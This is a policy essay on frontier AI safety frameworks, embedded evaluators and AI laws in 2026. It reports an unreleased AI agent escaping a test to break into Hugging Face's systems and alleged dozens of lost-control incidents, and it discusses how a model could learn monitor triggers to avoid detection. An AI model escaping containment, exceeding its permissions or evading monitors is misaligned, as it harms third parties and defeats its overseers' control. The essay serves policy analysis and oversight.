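GovAI gives another reason, which applies whenever a company judges its own compliance with a strict commitment. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could have been forced to do very expensive security work or pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. A strict commitment might therefore have made reports about risk less honest.

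#### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic now promises to delay "highly capable" models, those that cross its automated research threshold, in two situations:

- Anthropic has built such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to do the same. It then delays as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
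- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It then delays as needed until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk.

Neither duty applies if two companies are close together and one of them is careless. This is probably the most likely situation and may also be the most dangerous. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

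Outsiders would struggle to check whether either trigger had been met, because each depends on what rivals are building in secret. Anthropic expects that it will often lack this information too. In April 2026, it clarified that it might also pause in other circumstances. The current version says it "would strongly consider" doing so but does not require it to.

#### Did Anthropic break its word?

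Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

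A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, often when he asked about another promise he thought the company had broken. This is one person's account, but it suggests that staff described the policy as firmer than its text.

thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. Judged by the policy's text alone, Anthropic has the better case, because it followed its own procedure for changing the policy. But a promise that a company can cancel at will is closer to a statement of intent, and Anthropic benefited for more than two years from people treating its commitments as more than that.

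Under the May 2025 version of its safety framework, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. The higher of its two thresholds for AI research required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop state-backed thieves. In the month of the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could automate research. The rule was therefore more likely to constrain the company in 2026 than at any earlier time, though this doesn't prove that the company was avoiding it.

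GovAI's authors disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep a commitment it won't follow, and they already thought a pause was unlikely. This defence is reasonable, but it also implies that the original commitment was never worth much.

### Goals that moved

Anthropic's Roadmap goals are easier to check than its pause commitment, and several have already changed.

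On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for Phase 1 of the moonshot research from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted to use the people and resources for "leveling up across the board", a goal of making a "strong majority" of the improvements on a list of security measures by July 2027. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks, one of the ideas under study, would be feasible within the next one to two years.

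Anthropic gave priority to fixing many ordinary weaknesses, which may well be more useful than an ambitious research project. But this goal has a later deadline and is less exact, since a "strong majority" could mean 60% or 90%. The delay also matters because Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it hoped to have completed significant moonshot projects by then.

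Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". An outsider can hardly check whether it does this, since a team that has changed its priorities looks much like one that has fallen behind. The public log still helps because it gives the old date, the new date and the reasons for the change, which Anthropic published before the old date passed.

Another goal shows how a company can keep a precise promise and still leave the public with little. Anthropic had promised an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It finished the report on 29 March and promised to either publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that there wouldn't be one. On 5 May, five days early, it announced that it wouldn't set a new goal. Anthropic says it is working on a major data retention project anyway, but the public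 no longer has a date to hold it to.

### Scoring companies on vague promises

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple signed in July 2024. These commitments are much vaguer, but researchers have tried to check them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed.

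Researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. OpenAI got 25 points (83%) and Apple got 4 (13%). The average across companies was 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so its score is less informative than the others'.

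The commitments were too vague to check as written, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. One commitment was "empowering trust and safety teams". They gave a company a point for this if it identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. OpenAI didn't get the point, though it might have under a looser reading.

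Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 76%. This is respectable, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. Where the two disagreed, the whole team discussed the item and settled on a score. The team named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement.

Companies could also score points without doing much. The average score for watermarking and tracing the origin of audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. Meta got a point for child protection because it had partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

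Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% matches its count of the companies' scores.) A zero may mean that a company had poor security or that it kept good security secret. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing any evidence.

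The study is encouraging because it shows that outsiders can check promises systematically and publish their reasons. But the scores measure what companies disclosed against the researchers' own reading of the promises. They also don't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also suggest that companies could report on each commitment after six months.

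### Arguments for precise commitments

Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague terms make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. They found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major steps like pausing development. Companies also promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks may work better for managing a company's own risks than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

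In 2026, OpenAI paused more work than its published rules required, so the vagueness of its framework did no obvious harm that time. But nobody could have predicted those pauses from the framework, and if OpenAI doesn't pause after the next escape, critics may be unable to show that it broke any commitment.

Vague claims in test reports cause the same problem. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, contrasts two kinds of report. A company can say that it explored a model's dangerous abilities, or that it established an upper limit on them by giving the model harder and harder tasks until it failed. The second claim is far more useful to a reader because only it could turn out to be wrong.

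Frameworks have some value even if outsiders can't enforce them. Painter has seen companies hire more security and safety staff after writing one, because leaders realise that this work could delay their next model. A vague threshold probably prompts less hiring, since nobody can plan a budget around it.

#### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman and his co-authors published their critique through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed versions of the frameworks dated up to March 2025. None of these versions stated how much risk would remain after the safeguards, or how much would be acceptable.

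To show where the wording is too confident, they insert the words they think are missing. Where Anthropic wrote that its ASL-2 standard "is appropriate for all of our current models", they add "we believe". Where Google DeepMind describes measures for models that "pose risks", they change the phrase to "we assess to pose risks". These additions matter because a test can miss an ability that a model has, and the original wording doesn't allow for that.

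One paper proposes that developers estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and stop if it outweighs the benefits. It argues that even a guessed number is better than none, and cites NASA, which frequently publishes such estimates for its missions. Developers have since moved partway toward this. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess overall risk, and its Roadmap describes the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low (though not negligible)". Readers can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in a million.

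Even with numbers, not every such claim could be checked. If a company put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year, several years without one would be little evidence that the estimate was right. Claims about smaller, more frequent failures are much easier to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 leads to an escape, a company would need about 3,000 representative runs without one, which is feasible for a large developer.

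An estimate of the chance of catastrophe would still be worth publishing, because others could examine the reasoning and would notice if the company later accepted ten times as much risk. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic and its competitors have an incentive not to publish one, since an honest figure might frighten investors or lawmakers.

#### Can a company simply withdraw a precise commitment?

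The six tests don't prevent a company from deleting a clause the day before it applies. This is the critics' most serious objection to voluntary commitments, and more precise wording only partly answers it. Precise wording makes a withdrawal obvious and therefore more damaging to the company's reputation, but Anthropic accepted that damage when it withdrew a commitment in February.

A company could promise that any weakening of its framework takes effect six months after publication and never applies to a model already in training. The company could still weaken its framework for later models, but the notice period would help prevent it from doing so to accommodate a current one. Anthropic currently has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect.

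### Arguments for leaving room

#### The science is too young for fixed numbers

Anthropic's first policy included fixed numbers, such as 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities and a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic removed them in October 2024 because specific methods could become outdated and nobody could say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

Tests also become outdated as models improve, so a threshold based on a particular test might be out of date before the company next revises its framework. Painter describes a test for which METR designed research tasks that took skilled people a full working day. The models of the time already did about as well as people did in their first two hours.

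The argument is convincing for capability thresholds but not for the rest of a containment plan. A company doesn't need better science to say who can stop a model, how quickly they can do it, or when the company will tell a victim. GovAI suggests other precise commitments that Anthropic could easily have made in February, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

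Where the science really is weak, a company can specify what it will do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's old rule was to treat a model as over the threshold unless the company could show otherwise, so it could commit to a specific response without claiming that its tests were exact.

#### Stopping alone may not lower the risk

Anthropic worries that a developer that paused alone would hand the lead to careless rivals. Painter describes a harder case, in which dangerous systems are already widely available and a careful developer's inaction could increase the risk.

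This is a good argument against an unconditional promise to stop building better models, but a company can still state its exceptions precisely. Under the escape clause that Painter helped to develop, a company that thought inaction would be worse could continue, but it would notify the authorities, call for state intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger had arrived. Outsiders could check whether it had taken each of these steps.

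The argument is also much weaker for containment than for the pace of research. If an agent is attacking other companies' servers, shutting it down reduces the harm from that agent whatever competitors are doing. A developer can therefore promise to stop an escaped model without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

A pause in research might do some good even if only one company paused. GovAI notes that it would be a credible sign that the company considered the risks serious, and it might push governments to act when another Risk Report would not. OpenAI wants international standards for when development should slow or stop, which would remove much of the problem with pausing alone if other developers accepted them.

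#### Detail can help an attacker or a model

Anthropic redacts its Roadmap partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers. It also expects that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A model could learn a company's published rules from its training data or a web search. If those rules listed the exact behaviour that triggers the company's monitors, the model could use them to avoid triggering the monitors.

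These are good reasons to keep detector settings and unrepaired flaws secret, but not the whole plan. A model that knows it may have 30 minutes before anyone stops it could try to act faster, but shortening the delay is better than hiding it, since a capable model might guess its length anyway.

In the White House study, at least one company had published enough about its protection of model weights to satisfy each of the three indicators, while eleven had satisfied none. Wang and colleagues infer that at least some of those eleven could disclose more without weakening their security.

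#### Precise promises invite lawsuits

If a company promises to stop a model within 30 minutes and takes 40, its opponents can cite a clear breach. They would have a much harder case if it had promised only to "respond appropriately". Stelling and colleagues note that California can already fine a large developer for violating its own framework, though it isn't clear what would count as a violation.

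Enforcing voluntary promises can encourage vagueness, because companies will promise less if a breach has serious consequences. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring every company to include certain details, so that a vague plan no longer offered protection. A company can also word its commitments to allow for honest mistakes, for example by promising to meet a limit in 95% of cases and to explain every failure.

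### What could go to an auditor?

Most objections to precise commitments are objections to publishing them. A developer could give the sensitive details to an auditor and publish the auditor's verdict.

| Detail | Who could see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a model, and how quickly | Public | It reveals little about how to get past the safeguards. |
| Number of critical alerts and missed deadlines | Public, after a delay | Totals help readers judge performance without describing any flaw. |
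| Pass marks for safeguards | Auditor, before the tests; the public learns whether the company passed | The company can't lower the mark afterwards without the auditor knowing. |
| Detection rates for each kind of attack | Auditor | They would show an attacker what the monitors miss. |
| Unrepaired flaws | Auditor, with a date for the repair | Publication would invite attacks, while complete secrecy would allow delay. |
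| Evidence about competitors' progress | Auditor | It could show whether a condition such as Anthropic's "significant lead" applied. |

OpenAI could do the third of these fairly easily, because it already sets efficacy thresholds for its safeguards. If an auditor held a dated copy of those thresholds, the public would have some way of knowing whether the meaning of "sufficiently minimize" had changed after the tests.

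Anthropic's policy already describes a similar arrangement. In a full external review, reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must remove to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days and to say in them whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted material matters to their disagreements with the company. They can't reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the report and the company's conduct.

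Anthropic requires a full review only for significantly redacted reports on highly capable models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a public or private review of all or part of a report, but without such a request, many reports may never be reviewed. Since July 2026, Anthropic has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as every section has at least one. That makes it easier to find the right expertise, but a claim about misalignment may depend on how well the company's security works, so at least one reviewer should read the whole report.

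## Who checks the plans, and what does the law require?

Developers still do most of the checking of their own frameworks, but outsiders have started to do some of it, and several governments now require parts of it by law. A check's usefulness depends largely on what the checker can see and whether the developer can withhold the result.

| Form of check | What the checker may see | Who pays | Who can suppress a finding | What follows a failure |
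|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Everything, but the checker works for the developer | Developer | Developer | Bad publicity, or a fine if a law forbids false statements |
| Invited review | What the developer chooses to show, usually for a few weeks | Developer or reviewer | Often the developer, through redactions | The developer decides |
| Embedded evaluator | Many internal systems, for months | Developer or evaluator | The developer, within agreed limits | A critical public report |
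| Statutory audit | What the law entitles the auditor to see | Usually the developer | Depends on the law | A regulator can act on the report |
| Regulator | What it can obtain by subpoena or inspection | Taxpayers | Courts can keep material confidential | Fines or orders to change |

Invited reviews vary a lot. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, as OpenAI reported that August. They tested only publicly released models, so they couldn't find problems in training or internal use.

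METR and Redwood Research had much more access to OpenAI when they reviewed its monitoring in July and August 2026. But CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public received only a broad summary. The reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Readers therefore can't tell whether the summary leaves out something important.

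### Embedded evaluators: the pledges and the results

An embedded evaluator stays longer and sees more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures. For example, testing a model alone would not reveal that the company's monitors miss some of its internal uses.

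In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-level access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

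Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than those of the summer review at OpenAI, because readers will at least know when METR thinks a redaction is unjustified.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the second tier see less than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the first, lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. Anthropic could in principle suppress that review, though it says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

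Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, but the two companies also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. This is a good objection, since a firm that could lose a larger contract has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic has also been discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own funding, which avoids this conflict but limits the work to what donors will support.

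#### OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will examine alignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and will also assess its monitoring.
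- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo will have far less access than an employee. Its team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, on agreed claims about specific models. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

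Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

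Suppose an engineer who isn't on the approved list knows that a monitor was off for a weekend. She would have to tell her employer she wanted to talk to Apollo, which might deter her. If an approved colleague told Apollo instead, Apollo still couldn't publish the information unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. thezvi quotes a useful exception that lets Apollo say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

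OpenAI told the broadcaster that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. These are fair points about a pilot, and the assessors have strong reputations. But Altman promised "employee-like access", and thezvi is right that the pilot falls short of that.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, and none of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a training run. A company could also end the arrangement after an embarrassing report, unless a law prevented it.

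### What the laws demand of a framework

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is already in effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
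|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train | Large frontier developers, on a definition close to California's | General-purpose models on the EU market with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Required contents | Thresholds, safeguards, security of model weights, governance, incident response and internal use | Published safety protocols similar to California's | Risk assessment, risk tiers, safeguards, security and governance |
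| Incident reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | None, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors | None | The Code expects outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

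Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which fills the gap in the audit row. Mandatory audits are clearly better than voluntary ones, but they don't necessarily make the auditor independent. Companies generally choose and pay their own financial auditors, and the same arrangement here would preserve some of the conflict of interest that critics see in Accenture's role.

SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds, but the state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. Promises that used to be voluntary are therefore enforceable, even if they are badly worded. The law also forbids developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

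California's law requires safety frameworks to cover catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is much weaker. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to subvert monitoring counts without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a developer could plausibly argue that it had no duty to report a similar one.

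### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that doesn't do so faces no new penalty under it.

OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. thezvi points out that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge from earlier that month. The accord may have given OpenAI an easier promise to keep, because a narrow four-month project can count as an independent assessment even if it is nothing like working as an employee.

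### The AI Kill Switch Act and other federal bills

Congress has passed none of the main proposals. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require the developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

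The bill covers a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Companies would also have to preserve forensic records, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Those records would help investigators even if the shutdown came too late.

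The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, the incident that made it famous. It excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing, and covers only systems offered to third parties. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

Other bills would go in quite different directions:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
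| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents | Introduced on 15 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence permanently, halt some advanced models temporarily, and require federal approval for others | Introduced in September, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Create federal oversight of frontier AI and, as introduced, restrict state rules | Introduced, with changes under discussion |
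| AI Emergency Button Acts | Keep people in control of complex AI systems, in the words of one sponsor | The Senate blocked a fast-track attempt on 16 September; a House bill followed on 24 September |

The FRONTIER Act could affect the state laws most. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of those laws. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, circulated a summary on 19 November under which states could keep stronger protections, but no new bill text had followed a week later.

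Broad legislation has poor prospects. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the three bills then before them to advance. Lieu hopes that Congress will pass his narrower bill before the congressional term ends on 3 January. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, also supports a kill switch and says a deal before then is possible.

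#### Who would set the danger level?

SB 53 and the White House Accord let developers decide which capabilities are too dangerous. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would move much of that decision to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department would set safety requirements, inspect powerful models before release and be able to order dangerous ones off the internet. Some people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

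If the government set the thresholds, a company could not raise one just as its own model approached it. The thresholds would also apply to competitors, which would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. But the department would need people who understand the newest models, and its thresholds could go out of date as quickly as the developers' own. As a compromise, developers could propose thresholds but need a regulator's approval to weaken them.

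People also disagree about who should operate a kill switch. Senator John Kennedy wants companies, not "any government", to control it, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. Companies can act faster because their engineers run the computers. A government order would be useful mainly when a company doesn't want to stop, so the two powers could coexist.

### If a developer departs from its framework

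Suppose a developer publishes a framework that promises to stop, within 30 minutes, any model that reaches the internet without permission. During an internal test, an unreleased agent reaches the internet without permission and copies private files from another company. Nobody is hurt. Staff see the alert but let the agent run for three hours because the test is nearly finished, and the developer later says publicly that it followed its framework.

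Under the White House Accord, nobody could fine the company or order it to change. An embedded evaluator might discover the three-hour delay and publish it, but only if it had access to the relevant logs.

**In California**, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million because the company didn't follow its own framework, and perhaps another $1 million for the false statement. The state might not learn about the delay until later, since the company could argue that an escape without an injury is not a reportable incident.

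Starting in January 2027, New York could probably bring a similar case. Starting in 2028, an audit in Illinois might find the delay if the auditor looked at internal tests.

**In the European Union**, a company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined 3% of that, or $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict it. But the AI Act is aimed at models on the EU market, and the company would argue that an unreleased model falls outside it.

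If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act in its current form, the Act would probably give the Department of Homeland Security no power over this escape because it happened in a test.

#### California's case against OpenAI

A California lawsuit is already testing some of this. The state opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

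The state brought its claims under older laws rather than SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. These laws let the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its testing and give up any profits from unlawful practices, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines.

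The fines in this case could be small. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could count differently, such as by misleading statement, but the order to change would probably still matter more than the money.

OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

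The dispute also shows that a regulator doesn't automatically see everything. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed state officials several times. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, thinks the suit could produce a fuller account through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

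The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide inquiry, though such inquiries can take years, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other non-profits, asks a California court for orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Private groups can sue even if state officials are unwilling to act, but these groups will have to persuade the court that they are entitled to.

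### Risky use behind closed doors

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The events of 2026 strongly support him, because the worst known escape involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A law that applies only after release would not have covered it.

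Critics object to mandates for several reasons. Guthrie says a pause would leave the United States behind China. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a government too quick to order a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, points out that AI runs on phones, on laptops and in data centres, and that somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

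These are serious objections to stopping a widely used product, but they are much weaker against rules for internal use. An unreleased model has no customers who would lose a service, and it usually runs on computers its developer controls or rents. Requiring a company to record its tests and report escapes would take some staff time, but it wouldn't stop the company from competing with China.

The better objection is that a regulator could slow down useful safety research. Developers have to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a company that had to report every forbidden action in a test might run fewer tests. That is a good reason to exempt behaviour that stays inside the test environment, but not to exempt an agent that reaches someone else's computers, as the AI Kill Switch Act currently would. Lawmakers could fix this by ending the exemption as soon as a model acts on any outside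 system without permission, whether or not the developer has released the model.
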